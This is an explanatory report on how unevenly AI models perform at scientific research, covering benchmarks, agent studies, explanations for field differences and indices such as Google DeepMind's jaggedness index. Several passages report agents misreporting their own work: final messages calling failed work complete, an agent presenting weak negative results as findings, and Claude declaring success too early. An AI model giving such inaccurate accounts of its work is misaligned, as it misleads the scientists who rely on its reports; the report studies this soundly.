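The older programs combine a model trained on single reaction steps with a search algorithm. The best of the six combinations in the comparison solved 83 targets. GPT-5 solved 53, beating two of the combinations, one of them by a single target. GPT-4o, an older model without extended reasoning, solved 60, more than any newer language model. Its lead over GPT-5 is only about one standard error, and Song and colleagues ran each model once, so the result isn't good evidence that newer models have become worse at planning routes.

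### Feedback, retries and checks

The simple calculation treats every failed stage as the end of the project. In a search loop, most proposals can fail as long as a few are good. If each proposal has a one-in-ten chance of being an improvement, a round of ten will include at least one improvement 65% of the time.

Retries have a similar effect. Suppose the model in the earlier example can attempt its weakest stage five times and can always identify a correct result. Its chance of passing that stage rises from 20% to 67%, and its chance of completing the project from 14% to 48%.

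Repeated attempts only help if they fail for different reasons. A model that misunderstands the problem in the same way each time gains nothing from trying again. GPT-5 found no valid route for 47 of the 100 retrosynthesis targets, even with up to 100 queries. The system also needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. In SDE, a program does this with little compute. In other research, the model may have to judge its own work, and that check can also fail.

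### Twelve models on 97 research tasks

*FrontierChallenge* (2026), by Su, Feng and colleagues at the AI developer Apodex, tests newer models on longer tasks. Each task has a fixed goal and fixed data, and the model must produce everything a scientist would hand over at the end. In one task, the model receives 18 microscope images of cells growing back over a gap. It has to measure the gap in each image, calculate how quickly the gap closed and test whether two groups of cells differ. It then hands over its program, two tables, two charts and a report.

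Su and colleagues collected 300 tasks and published results for 97, which they chose at random from those that can be graded without specialised graphics processors. They ran twelve models in three harnesses. A task counts as passed only if the work meets every requirement, but they also report an average score that gives partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did best, each passing 20 tasks (20.6%), although their average scores were 87.9 and 86.6 out of 100. The table shows the best result in each field.

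| Field | Tasks | Highest average score | Highest pass rate | Model with highest pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% | Grok 4.6 |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.6 |
| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% | Kimi K3 |
| Materials characterisation | 22 | 88.1 | 9% | not stated |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
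| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% | none |

Nearly all the successes came from two fields that rely on computer simulation. Grok 4.6 passed 12 tasks in quantum chemistry and 6 in molecular dynamics, but only 2 of the other 61 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 11 and 6 in those two fields and 3 of the other tasks. The 20% in life science is just two tasks out of ten. Su and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the sciences by difficulty, since the tasks aren't a representative sample of each field.

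The best model varied by field here too. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 16 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol in quantum chemistry but 5 points higher in molecular dynamics.

The stage calculation would predict high average scores and low pass rates for work with many requirements. If a task had 20 equally important requirements and a model met each one 95% of the time, its average score would be 95 but it would pass only 36% of tasks. This can't fully explain electrochemistry, where the best average was 94.9 but no model passed any of the six tasks. A model with a 36% chance of passing each task would fail all six only about 7% of the time. The models may all have missed the same requirements, or the grading may have been too strict.

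Strict grading may explain some of the failures. For requirements that a program can't check, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models tested, marks the work three times and the grader averages the marks. A task needs at least 99.9 points to pass, so losing a single point in one of the three rounds is enough to fail it. GPT-5.6 Sol marked the work as falling short in 97% of failures in materials characterisation and 95% in analytical chemistry, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. Part of the difference between fields may therefore come from how much of the grading was left to GPT-5.6 Sol.

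Apodex's own model, also in the comparison, passed 12.4% of the tasks in the company's harness and 10.3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), the report on that model, describes the 97 tasks as part of an internal benchmark collection. The model's developers may therefore have had the tasks in mind while they worked on it, but it still finished well behind the leaders.

The agents' claims to have finished were a poor guide to whether they had. Of 970 runs in Claude Code, 121 passed. The final message described the work as complete in 90% of the passing runs and 75.5% of the others. Runs with such a message therefore passed 14.5% of the time, against 12.5% for all runs. Some of these messages came with work that was nearly complete, but they would give a scientist almost no help in finding the runs that met every requirement.

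Errors during a run mattered less than the simple theory implies. At least one software tool returned an error in 94% of passing runs and 81% of failing ones. Agents often recovered from these errors, perhaps because they got an error message, which they don't get for a mistake like leaving a label off a chart.

### Choosing the experiments

FrontierChallenge specifies from the start what the model has to deliver. DiscoveryWorld, a simulation from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also tests whether an agent can decide which experiments to run. It has 120 tasks set in a fictional space colony, such as finding the cause of an outbreak of illness. The agent has to form hypotheses, collect evidence and explain its findings, often over hundreds of actions. The agent can't simply recall the answer, because the setting is invented.

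Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery*, from April 2026, reports that some of the best agents complete about 20% of the harder tasks, while scientists with advanced degrees complete about 70% on average. The agents date from about early 2025, and Peter Jansen, who led the work, doubts that newer ones are much better, though this is a guess. On ScienceWorld, an easier simulation with school experiments, the best scores rose from below 10% in 2022 to the low 80s by early 2025, so older results of this kind can be a poor guide to current models.

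Newer agents have also struggled with real, open-ended questions. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up their findings. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions and could judge the work in detail, then reviewed what the agent wrote.

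The agent did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Its initial ideas were close to the authors' own. It tested them on small datasets it had assembled by hand or generated, and treated weak negative results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half its budget for model use.

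The projects failed despite repeated feedback. The agent had other AI systems review its drafts over dozens of rounds, and they raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. None of the AI reviews recommended acceptance. The agent responded mostly by adding caveats and kept the same research design. In SDE's loop, a program discards weak candidates regardless of the model's assessment, but in these projects the agent had to decide for itself to abandon an approach, and it rarely did.

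Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and saw nearly all the same failures, which makes it less likely that the first harness caused them. But two papers in one field are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Such a preference may have lowered the scores, but the scores were low enough that it probably didn't decide the outcome.

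Anonymous peer review avoids that bias but is a noisy measure. The AI system AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a 2025 conference workshop, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes. One acceptance is therefore weak evidence of how often a system produces good research.

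### Predicting which results will come true

Predicting which candidates will work matters much more when each test takes months in a laboratory than when a scientist can test a thousand on a computer. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models can make such predictions. Wu, Lu and colleagues turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026 into questions about whether, how and when each would happen. The main results cover events after each model's training data ended.

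GPT-5.4, the newest of the six models, chose the right method from four options 79% of the time. It scored 49% on yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen. None of the six scored above 53% on those questions, and answering "no" every time would have scored 57%.

Part of this weakness may come from the questions. One asked whether research would show, by December 2025, that a particular type of drug improved pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without worsening the effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by then. That is a sensible way to forecast, but Wu and colleagues had based the question on a finding that did appear. The model also answered yes to a false, altered version of the claim.

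GPT-5.4 scored about 50% on yes-or-no questions about events from before its training data ended, hardly any better than on questions about later events. It should have scored much higher on the earlier events if its only problem were predicting the future. It may instead be unable to tell a true finding from a slightly altered one, whether the finding is past or future.

The models also had to propose their own methods, which another language model graded out of ten. GPT-5.4 scored 3.3 for how closely its proposals matched what the researchers had done. The models' feasibility scores were higher, between 4.8 and 6.0. A workable plan that differs from the published one isn't necessarily worse, so the match score is better evidence of how well models predict what researchers will do than of how good their ideas are.

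The older Llama 3.3 was best at predicting dates, while GPT-5.4's predictions were on average 9.5 months too late. But all the events fell within 27 months, so a model that always answered February 2025 would have been within 13 months of every one. A model could therefore score well by guessing near the middle of that period, without understanding how long research takes.

Wu and colleagues also let models search the web while forecasting a sample of 500 events. Searches limited to sources from before the training cutoff improved the forecasts, so some of the errors came from knowledge the models lacked or didn't use. Unrestricted searches, which could turn up the results, improved the forecasts further.

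## Why models are stronger at some kinds of scientific work

Models' uneven results in science may come partly from gaps in their knowledge, but researchers have also pointed to how companies train models, how problems are presented to them, and what software they can use. These explanations are hard to separate because the same subjects tend to have several advantages at once. In mathematics, for example, a computer can check many answers, much of the literature is public, problems are easy to write as text, and good software exists. To find out which advantage matters, researchers would have to change one while keeping the others fixed, and few tests of frontier models do that.

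### Answers that a computer can check

After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it with *reinforcement learning*, which makes whatever led to success more likely. Suppose the model tries to solve an equation eight times and succeeds twice. A program gives each right attempt a reward of 1 and each wrong one a reward of 0. A common method compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.25. The right attempts are 0.75 above average and the wrong ones 0.25 below, so training makes the steps in the right attempts more likely and the steps in the wrong ones less likely.

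A model can learn to solve problems by trial and error without being shown how, but this takes a huge number of attempts, and each one has to be checked. A program can check an equation in a fraction of a second, but a laboratory has to make a newly designed protein and measure it to check whether it binds to its target. Developers can therefore do far more of this kind of training in mathematics and programming than in most of biology.

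Reinforcement learning can also widen gaps that already exist. When training compares the reward for each of eight attempts at a problem with the group's average, the model learns nothing from that problem if all eight fail. A model that solves some kind of problem 30% of the time will produce a mixture of right and wrong answers in 94% of groups of eight, compared with 8% of groups if it solves them 1% of the time.

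Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that most recent discoveries by AI systems have come in areas where checking is relatively fast. Its main example is mathematics, where agents are solving several of the problems left by Paul Erdős each month. This fits the theory that models are stronger where checking is fast, but it would also be true if models were equally good at everything, because a discovery counts only once someone has confirmed it, and fields with fast checks will have more confirmed discoveries. Anthropic also reports that Claude designed proteins to bind a variety of targets as well as leading human experts, or better, so models can evidently get good results even where checks are slow and expensive.

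### DeepSeek-V3.1 and DeepSeek-R1

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of models with and without extended reasoning is SDE's test of two DeepSeek models, V3.1, which answered without it, and R1, which reasoned first. According to Song and colleagues, both have the same *base model*, the network produced by initial training on text. R1 did better in all four sciences and in most scenarios. On Lipinski's rule of five, it scored 1.00 and V3.1 scored 0.65.

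Reasoning would plausibly help with this rule, which limits a molecule's weight, how well it dissolves in fat compared with water, and how many sites it has for hydrogen bonding. A model has to count atoms, estimate each property and compare it with the limit. R1 can write out these steps before it answers.

R1 and V3.1 were built on slightly different base models. Song and colleagues cite DeepSeek's paper on R1, which used the original V3 base. V3.1 came out seven months later, and according to DeepSeek's release notes, its base is the V3 base trained on another 840 billion tokens, or word fragments, to improve its handling of long documents. If this extra training had any effect on performance on SDE's questions, it probably helped V3.1, so it is unlikely to explain R1's lead.

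A more serious problem is that R1 had different reinforcement learning and also used more compute for each answer, so the comparison changes two things at once. Running V3.1 with its own reasoning mode on and off would have kept the model the same.

Song and colleagues ran such a test on GPT-5, changing only how much it reasoned. The table shows its scores at the medium and high settings.

| Field | Medium | High |
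|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Chemistry | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Materials | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Physics | 0.58 | 0.60 |

They conclude that extra reasoning has diminishing returns. That seems right for three of the fields, but the gain of 0.07 in chemistry isn't obviously negligible. That gain may not be real, though, because six of the 12 chemistry scenarios have ten questions or fewer.

In some of the projects, reasoning gave no clear advantage. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, found more synthesis routes than GPT-5 did with reasoning, and on proteins the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 barely beat GPT-5-chat, which does not use reasoning. Longer reasoning may do little to prevent errors such as GPT-5's incorrectly written molecules. But on metal complexes, all three reasoning models beat GPT-5-chat.

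Reasoning could make models more uneven because it helps a lot with some tasks and hardly at all with others. The DeepSeek comparison is good evidence that it helps with Lipinski's rule, though Song and colleagues picked that scenario as a striking example. The evidence that it doesn't help elsewhere is weaker, since it comes mostly from comparing models that also differ in other ways.

### Published data

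A model should learn a subject better if its training text covers the subject often and clearly. Song and colleagues observe that models helped most in projects with plenty of well-organised public data, such as protein design and the search for new crystals. But those projects also had programs that could easily score each proposal, so the data may not be why the models helped more there.

In retrosynthesis, the models did worse than the best older programs, even though the project's example routes came from a large public collection of reactions in American patents. Public data also exists for NMR, where GPT-5 did badly. Perhaps the form of the data matters more than the amount. A database can pair thousands of spectra with the right molecules but leave out how a chemist gets from one to the other, and a model that learns from text may need that explanation.

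The role of published data is, for now, a plausible conjecture. Testing it properly would require training the same model twice, once with a field's literature and once without it, which would be very expensive for a frontier model.

### Spectra, strings and three-dimensional structures

Chemists can draw a molecule, but a language model usually receives it as a line of text in a notation called SMILES. Ethanol, for example, is CCO, where each C is a carbon atom, the O is an oxygen atom, and the hydrogen atoms are implied. It can also be written as OCC. A ring of six carbon atoms is C1CCCCC1, where the two 1s mean that the first and last atoms are bonded, even though they are at opposite ends of the string.

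Stereochemistry is harder still. SMILES uses the symbols @ and @@ to show how the groups around an atom are arranged in space, but their meaning depends on the order in which the string lists the groups. If two groups swap places in the string, the same molecule can need the other symbol. This could help explain why models averaged only 35% on stereochemistry in the olympiad comparison, though they also have trouble with spatial problems that don't involve SMILES.

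Song and colleagues found that models which often wrote invalid SMILES in synthesis routes weren't bad at SMILES in general. They made the errors when they also had to keep track of a route. The notation was the same in both cases, so it can't fully explain errors with molecules, and having to track the route probably contributed.

Crystals are another difficult case for the theory. Language models lack the built-in rule, found in some specialised networks, that a structure stays the same when it is rotated. They still did well in SDE's crystal project, with help from a program. Song and colleagues link this success to the models' good scores on working out a crystal's dimensions from X-ray data. But the scoring was generous. It gave credit for each dimension within 3 ångströms of the right value, and many crystals have dimensions of only 5 to 15 ångströms.

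A fairly easy way to test the effect of representation directly would be to give one model the same molecules as text, pictures and lists of coordinates. SDE's results can't isolate this effect, because scenarios with different kinds of input also involve different tasks.

### Tools

Some problems that are difficult for a model working alone become trivial when it can run the right program. SDE includes questions about simple molecular properties, and the official answers came from RDKit, a free chemistry program. A model with access to RDKit could run the same calculations and get nearly all of these questions right. When a model doesn't have RDKit, the questions partly test whether it can do the program's arithmetic in text. The gap between V3.1 and R1 on Lipinski's rule would probably shrink or disappear if both models could use RDKit.

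Tools can increase unevenness because some fields have much better software than others. The Scientist reports that Claude Science, a research toolkit Anthropic announced in June 2026, has more than 60 ready-made connectors for fields such as genomics and structural biology. A scientist in a field without standard databases and programs would gain less from these connectors.

The evidence that tools matter is stronger than the evidence for most other causes, because testers can change the software while keeping the model the same. GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles after such a change. This shows that software can have a large effect, but not how much of the difference in models' ability between chemistry and biology is due to software.

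### Unwritten laboratory knowledge

Experimental scientists learn a lot by watching other people. They may recognise a failing reaction by its colour or know that a particular instrument drifts on humid days, but papers often leave out such details. Failed experiments also tend to go unpublished. A model trained on text would therefore be better at explaining an experiment than at making it work.

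This is plausible, but question-based tests are badly suited to measuring it. Once a specialist writes down a question and its answer, as SDE's specialists did for experimental techniques, the knowledge is no longer unwritten. A model could therefore score well on such a test and still be weak on knowledge that nobody has written down.

Models did relatively well on one set of questions about laboratory work, on how to make *metal–organic frameworks* (porous crystals of metal ions joined by organic molecules). Knowing published recipes may be enough to answer those questions. A better test would compare the results of people who follow a model's instructions in the laboratory with the results of people who follow an expert's.

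### What companies train for

Companies choose which problems to collect for training and which skills to pay experts to demonstrate. Anthropic says it has "invested heavily" in scientific work, and that Claude Opus 4.5 was significantly better at interpreting figures, computational biology and understanding proteins. Different choices at other companies would explain why the best model changes from field to field, and might also explain the specialisation that statistical analyses of many benchmarks find.

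Opus 4.5 may also have improved at things Anthropic didn't focus on. To show that the investment caused the gains, one would need to compare the targeted skills with similar ones that got no special attention, but companies rarely publish enough about their training for outsiders to do this. The investment plausibly helped, since it would be odd if a company trained for a skill and saw no benefit, but this gives little indication of how much it helped.

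### Errors that models share

Company choices can explain differences between models, but models from different companies also share many strengths and weaknesses. Song and colleagues compared GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found that the scenario scores of any two had a correlation above 0.8 in chemistry and physics. Physics has only seven scenarios, so a correlation of 0.8 there could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97.

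All four models also missed the same four of the 22 questions on making metal–organic frameworks. If each model had a 75% chance of answering each question correctly and their errors were independent, all four would miss a given question one time in 256. The expected number of such questions among the 22 would be about 0.1, so chance is a poor explanation. Song and colleagues call these failures "the same mistake", but their chart shows only whether each answer was right or wrong, so the models may have given different wrong answers.

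Different models' scores are highly correlated across scenarios. Song and colleagues think the likely cause is that companies train their models on similar data. But the scores would also be correlated if some scenarios had harder questions, so the correlations don't favor either explanation.

GPT-5 Pro scores higher than GPT-5 on SDE-hard, though the two models probably learned from much the same text. This suggests that at least some of GPT-5's errors come from the difficulty of the questions rather than gaps in its training text. Longer reasoning may have been enough to answer those questions, although some of GPT-5 Pro's extra correct answers could be lucky guesses.

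Faulty answer keys would also make good models fail together. Expert review doesn't catch every error, as the physics benchmarks showed. Song and colleagues took some of SDE's questions from older datasets, including GPQA, and they criticise older benchmarks for containing wrong answers.

The wrong answers would help to separate these explanations. If a question has three equally plausible wrong options, four models that all miss it and choose independently will pick the same one only once in 27 times. Frequent agreement would suggest a common source of error, an unusually plausible wrong option, or an error in the answer key that marks correct answers wrong. A specialist could find errors in the key by working out the answers again. Separating the other two explanations would require models trained on different text.

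The explanations also have different implications for *majority voting*, in which several models answer and the most common answer wins. If three models are each right 80% of the time, the majority will be right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they learned the same falsehoods and always fail together. Adding another company's model would then help only if its training was different.

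On hard questions, whether voting helps depends on how often the models give the same wrong answer. Suppose three models each have a 40% chance of being right. If their wrong answers are always the same, voting lowers the success rate to 35%. If their wrong answers are spread evenly over three options and ties are settled at random, voting raises it to 45%. More reasoning or better tools would probably help more than extra votes.

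If the benchmark's answer key is wrong, the vote may produce the correct answer and still get no credit, which would make voting look useless when it isn't.

Song and colleagues expect voting to bring limited gains on the hardest questions, and all three explanations support that expectation for benchmark scores. Combining models did increase the number of ideas in SciAidanBench, where the aim was variety rather than agreement on one answer. Agreement among four companies' models is weaker confirmation for a scientist than agreement among four independent experts.

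### Problems that suit Claude

Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard and a visiting researcher at Anthropic, has tried to work with this unevenness by choosing problems that suit the model. In an earlier project, he supervised Claude through a theoretical physics paper, which took two weeks instead of the usual year and went through more than 110 drafts. He found Claude capable but so sloppy that he needed his own expertise to judge whether its work was accurate.

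In *Claude-shaped science* (October 2026), Schwartz describes letting Claude look for problems that suited its abilities, then working with specialists to steer the results towards questions their fields cared about. According to NDTV Profit's summary of his reasoning, a person can state a problem in mathematics completely and check the answer absolutely, but most science isn't like that. Schwartz calls the result an "impedance mismatch", a term from physics for two systems that each work well but are poorly matched.

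Schwartz's solution was BootLoops, a collection of programs for exact calculation. In *BootLoops*, Schwartz (2026) explains that Claude plans a calculation, runs the programs and writes new ones where necessary, while a person sets the targets and standards. The programs produce every number. Claude doesn't change from one problem to the next, but the toolkit grows, so any improvement within the project comes from the software.

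The approach depends on finding the same mathematics in different fields. Particle physicists have methods for simplifying the integrals they use to predict collisions, and some of these methods also work on integrals that biologists use to compare evolutionary trees. Few people know both fields well enough to notice this, but a language model has learned from the literature of both.

Exact calculation can answer questions that the usual methods can't. Biologists often estimate the probability of an evolutionary tree by random sampling, which leaves a margin of error. Two estimates of 0.31, each plus or minus 0.01, don't show whether the true values are equal. BootLoops can calculate some of these quantities as exact fractions. *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints* (UA.News, citing Science News) reports that two possible patterns of relationships among humans, chimpanzees, gorillas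 and orangutans have exactly the same probability.

Other calculations succeeded for similar reasons. BootLoops computed 30 difficult integrals in particle physics, 15 of them for the first time. *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026) describes a separate project, in which von Hippel challenged AI companies to do a calculation in his former field that physicists understood in principle but that seemed infeasible in practice. Claude completed it about a month later. He chose a calculation rather than a new idea because nobody can tell how hard an idea is to find until someone has found it.

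Schwartz reports 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. They include a model of how trees grow and die in forests, a study of 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations and a database of word stress in more than 6,000 languages. The total is better evidence of Claude's speed and range than of its ability in each field, because Schwartz looked for problems that suited Claude and a count of manuscripts leaves out failed attempts. Claude had also improved since his earlier project, so the choice of problems can't fully explain the higher output.

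Specialists' reactions were mixed. NDTV Profit reports that many of the results were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable. An ecologist told Schwartz that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. UA.News reports that the system tends to rely on older, frequently cited research. We would expect this if models learn best what their training text repeats most, but a search for well-known papers would have the same effect.

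These reactions support part of Schwartz's argument. Exact programs could make the ecological calculation correct, but they couldn't make the question interesting, and Schwartz doesn't trust Claude to judge whether a question is interesting. He also says Claude declares success too early. He can catch such errors in physics, but he admits that in unfamiliar fields he tends to agree with Claude. In most of the 18 fields, then, the quality of the work depends on the specialists who check it.

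## Measuring how uneven a single model is

Schwartz found problems that suited Claude by letting Claude search for them. A scientist could choose such problems more quickly with an *ability profile*, a list of one model's scores across fields or tasks. Because tests differ in difficulty, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind compare each score with people's scores on the same test, then condense the results into their *jaggedness index*.

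### The jaggedness index

The calculation starts with a set of tasks and a group of people. For each task *i*, it needs the model's score *xᵢ*, the people's average score *μᵢ* and the standard deviation of their scores *σᵢ*, which describes how widely people differ from one another. The model's *z-score* is its distance from the average person, in standard deviations:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

If people's scores follow a bell curve, a model with a z-score of 1 did better than about 84% of people, and a model with a z-score of 2 did better than about 98%.

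Models are so far ahead of people at some tasks that one extreme value could swamp the others. Morris and colleagues therefore set a limit, C, for which they suggest 3. Any z-score above C becomes C, and any below −C becomes −C:

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, zᵢ))

These limited z-scores make up the *jaggedness profile*, and the index J is their standard deviation:

J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

N is the number of tasks and z̄′ is the average of the limited z-scores. J ranges from 0, for a perfectly even model, to C.

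Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Gemini models, a mathematics contest and a set of visual puzzles.

| | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| People's average | 6.24 out of 15 | 64.2% |
| People's standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

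With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores. It is about 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro, a change (ΔJ) of −0.60, which Morris and colleagues interpret as Gemini becoming smoother. The newer model gained 1.49 standard deviations on the puzzles, its weaker area, and only 0.30 in mathematics, which narrowed the gap between the two.

These numbers are meant only to illustrate the method, and real measurements are left to later research. Two tasks can't show how uneven either model is in general, and neither task is scientific research.

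### How J can change when unevenness doesn't

Part of the fall in J comes from the tests' maximum scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already so close to full marks in mathematics that a successor could gain at most 0.51 standard deviations there, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. Any large improvement therefore had to come mostly from the puzzles and lower J. A model with full marks on both tests would still have a J of 0.47, because its z-scores would be 2.50 and 1.57.

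The limit C causes a similar problem. If a model is 5 standard deviations above people on one task and 9 above them on another, both values become 3. J is then 0, the score of a perfectly even model, although the two results are four standard deviations apart. J can also fall while the gap grows. Suppose one model has z-scores of 3 and 1, and its successor has 9 and 3. J drops from 1 to 0, but without the limit it would have risen from 1 to 3.

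Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is somewhat arbitrary. They suggest tying it to a human level, such as the 99th percentile (a z-score of 2.3) or the 99.9th (3.1). That would make C easier to interpret, but J would still not reflect any differences beyond the limit. Publishing the original z-scores next to the limited ones would be a simple fix.

Measurement error usually pushes J up. A model's score on 20 questions, such as one of SDE's biology scenarios, can easily be off by 0.10. If people's scores on such a test had a standard deviation of 0.15, that error would be two-thirds of a human standard deviation. A perfectly even model that took ten of these tests would get a J of about 0.6 from this error alone. Shorter tests would therefore make models look more jagged. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the estimated error variance from J² before taking the square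 root.

### The people in the comparison

The Gemini example uses two very different comparison groups. Students qualify for the AIME through earlier contests, and Morris and colleagues describe them as experts, while the people who solved the puzzles were a general sample. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well ahead of strong mathematics students and somewhat behind ordinary adults, but J is calculated as if those two distances were in the same unit.

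The choice of group strongly affects the result. Suppose ordinary adults took the AIME and averaged 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 1. Both Gemini models would far exceed the limit in mathematics, so their z-scores there would be set to 3. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, each more than a third higher than in the original example, even though the models' answers were exactly the same.

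In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) would make the comparison stricter by giving people and AI systems the same tests, instructions, answer format and tools. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The human reference group would be a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Burnell and colleagues replace z-scores with the percentage of people a system outperforms, which is easier to understand and doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve. So far they have published only profiles of hypothetical systems.

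The reference group is suitable for measuring general abilities such as attention and memory, but not research ability. A model that is mediocre by specialists' standards could outperform 99% of the sample in every science, so its scores would all look similarly high. Recruiting enough specialists in each field would solve this but cost much more.

Many research tasks have no suitable human baseline. The two NeurIPS papers took months of work, and paying 30 other teams to do the same would be far too expensive. Without several attempts by different people, there is no standard deviation to divide by. Tasks that no person can do are also a problem. If everyone scores zero, σ is zero, and any success puts the model at the limit. A model that solved 1% of such a task would get the same z-score as one that solved all of it.

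Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, measure a model's abilities without human test-takers. They compare a model to a high jumper, whose 85% success rate is of little use without the heights of the bars. They therefore wrote a scale from 0 to 5 for each of 18 abilities, including working memory and understanding other people's thoughts, and had a language model rate how much of each ability each question requires. A model's profile shows, for each ability, the level at which it starts to fail.

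Prunty and colleagues checked that the method could recover the abilities of simulated test-takers, then used it to profile six AI systems. The results varied more between abilities than between model families, which fits the evidence that models from different companies share many strengths and weaknesses. The method still measures models against people, though less directly. Prunty and colleagues set the levels of demand by judgement, so that most adults should be able to meet level 1 and only a small minority level 5. If fewer people reach level 4 for one ability than for another, a model can look uneven simply because the scales don't match.

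### The choice of tasks

J gives every task equal weight, so adding similar tasks can change it a lot. Suppose a researcher gave Gemini 2.5 Pro eight more mathematics tests and it had a z-score of 1.99 on each. With nine mathematics tests and one set of puzzles, J would fall from 1.50 to 0.90 without any change in the model, as large a fall as the one between the two Gemini generations.

Morris and colleagues suggest choosing tasks from an existing list made for another purpose. Psychologists' lists of mental abilities have only ten to twenty main categories, which keeps a profile readable, but a model's score for "memory" is a poor guide to whether it can plan a synthesis. Lists of practical skills are closer to actual work but can be very long. The European Commission's has about 14,000 skills. A third option is to use the tasks people already give to AI systems. These are clearly relevant,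 but the list would lag behind what models can do, because people seldom give models work they expect them to fail at.

For science, practical skills seem the best of these. A chemist needs to know how well a model plans reactions and interprets spectra, and there is still little evidence that a general reasoning test predicts success at either. The list of skills would have to come from the work of a particular field, and two reasonable lists could produce different values of J.

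Another index needs no human scores but answers a different question. *ReLE* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese language models, divides ability into 22 dimensions and calculates how strongly models' scores in each pair of dimensions correlate. The index is 1 minus the average correlation:

I = 1 − ρ̄

A low value of I means that models that do well in one dimension tend to do well in the others. In the earlier hypothetical parallel case, model A beat model B by ten points in every science. The fields are perfectly correlated, so I is 0, even though both models scored 40 points higher in chemistry than in physics. The index measures how much the ranking of a group of models depends on the subject, so it is undefined for a single model.

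### Averages that penalise weak areas

J doesn't measure how good a model is, so some researchers prefer a single score that combines level and evenness. In the usual average, the arithmetic mean, a strength can fully offset a weakness. A *geometric mean* multiplies the *n* scores and takes the *n*th root, so one very low score pulls the result down sharply. A *harmonic mean* divides *n* by the sum of 1/score and penalizes low scores even more. The minimum uses only the lowest score. The table compares two imaginary profiles.

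| Scores in three areas | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The argument for the geometric mean is good when a project is a chain of independent stages. If these scores were the chances of completing three such stages, the chance of completing the project would be the cube of the geometric mean, which is 22% for the even profile and 7% for the uneven one. The argument is weaker when retries or software can make up for a bad stage.

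In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They test ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence and take a plain arithmetic average, so each ability contributes up to 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

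The total depends on the ten weights, and the theory doesn't require them to be equal. If storing memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44%. If it didn't count at all, GPT-5 would score 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% and still be badly impaired because it had no long-term memory, so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

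Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, reanalyses those scores with an average that penalises weakness. It uses a general formula with an adjustable exponent *p*:

Mₚ = ( (1/n) × Σ sᵢᵖ )^(1/p)

Here *sᵢ* is the score for ability *i*. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when it is −1. As *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. Rather than pick one value, Fourati averages the results over every *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score falls to 7% and GPT-5's to 24%. (Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point higher than the total in *A Definition of AGI*.)

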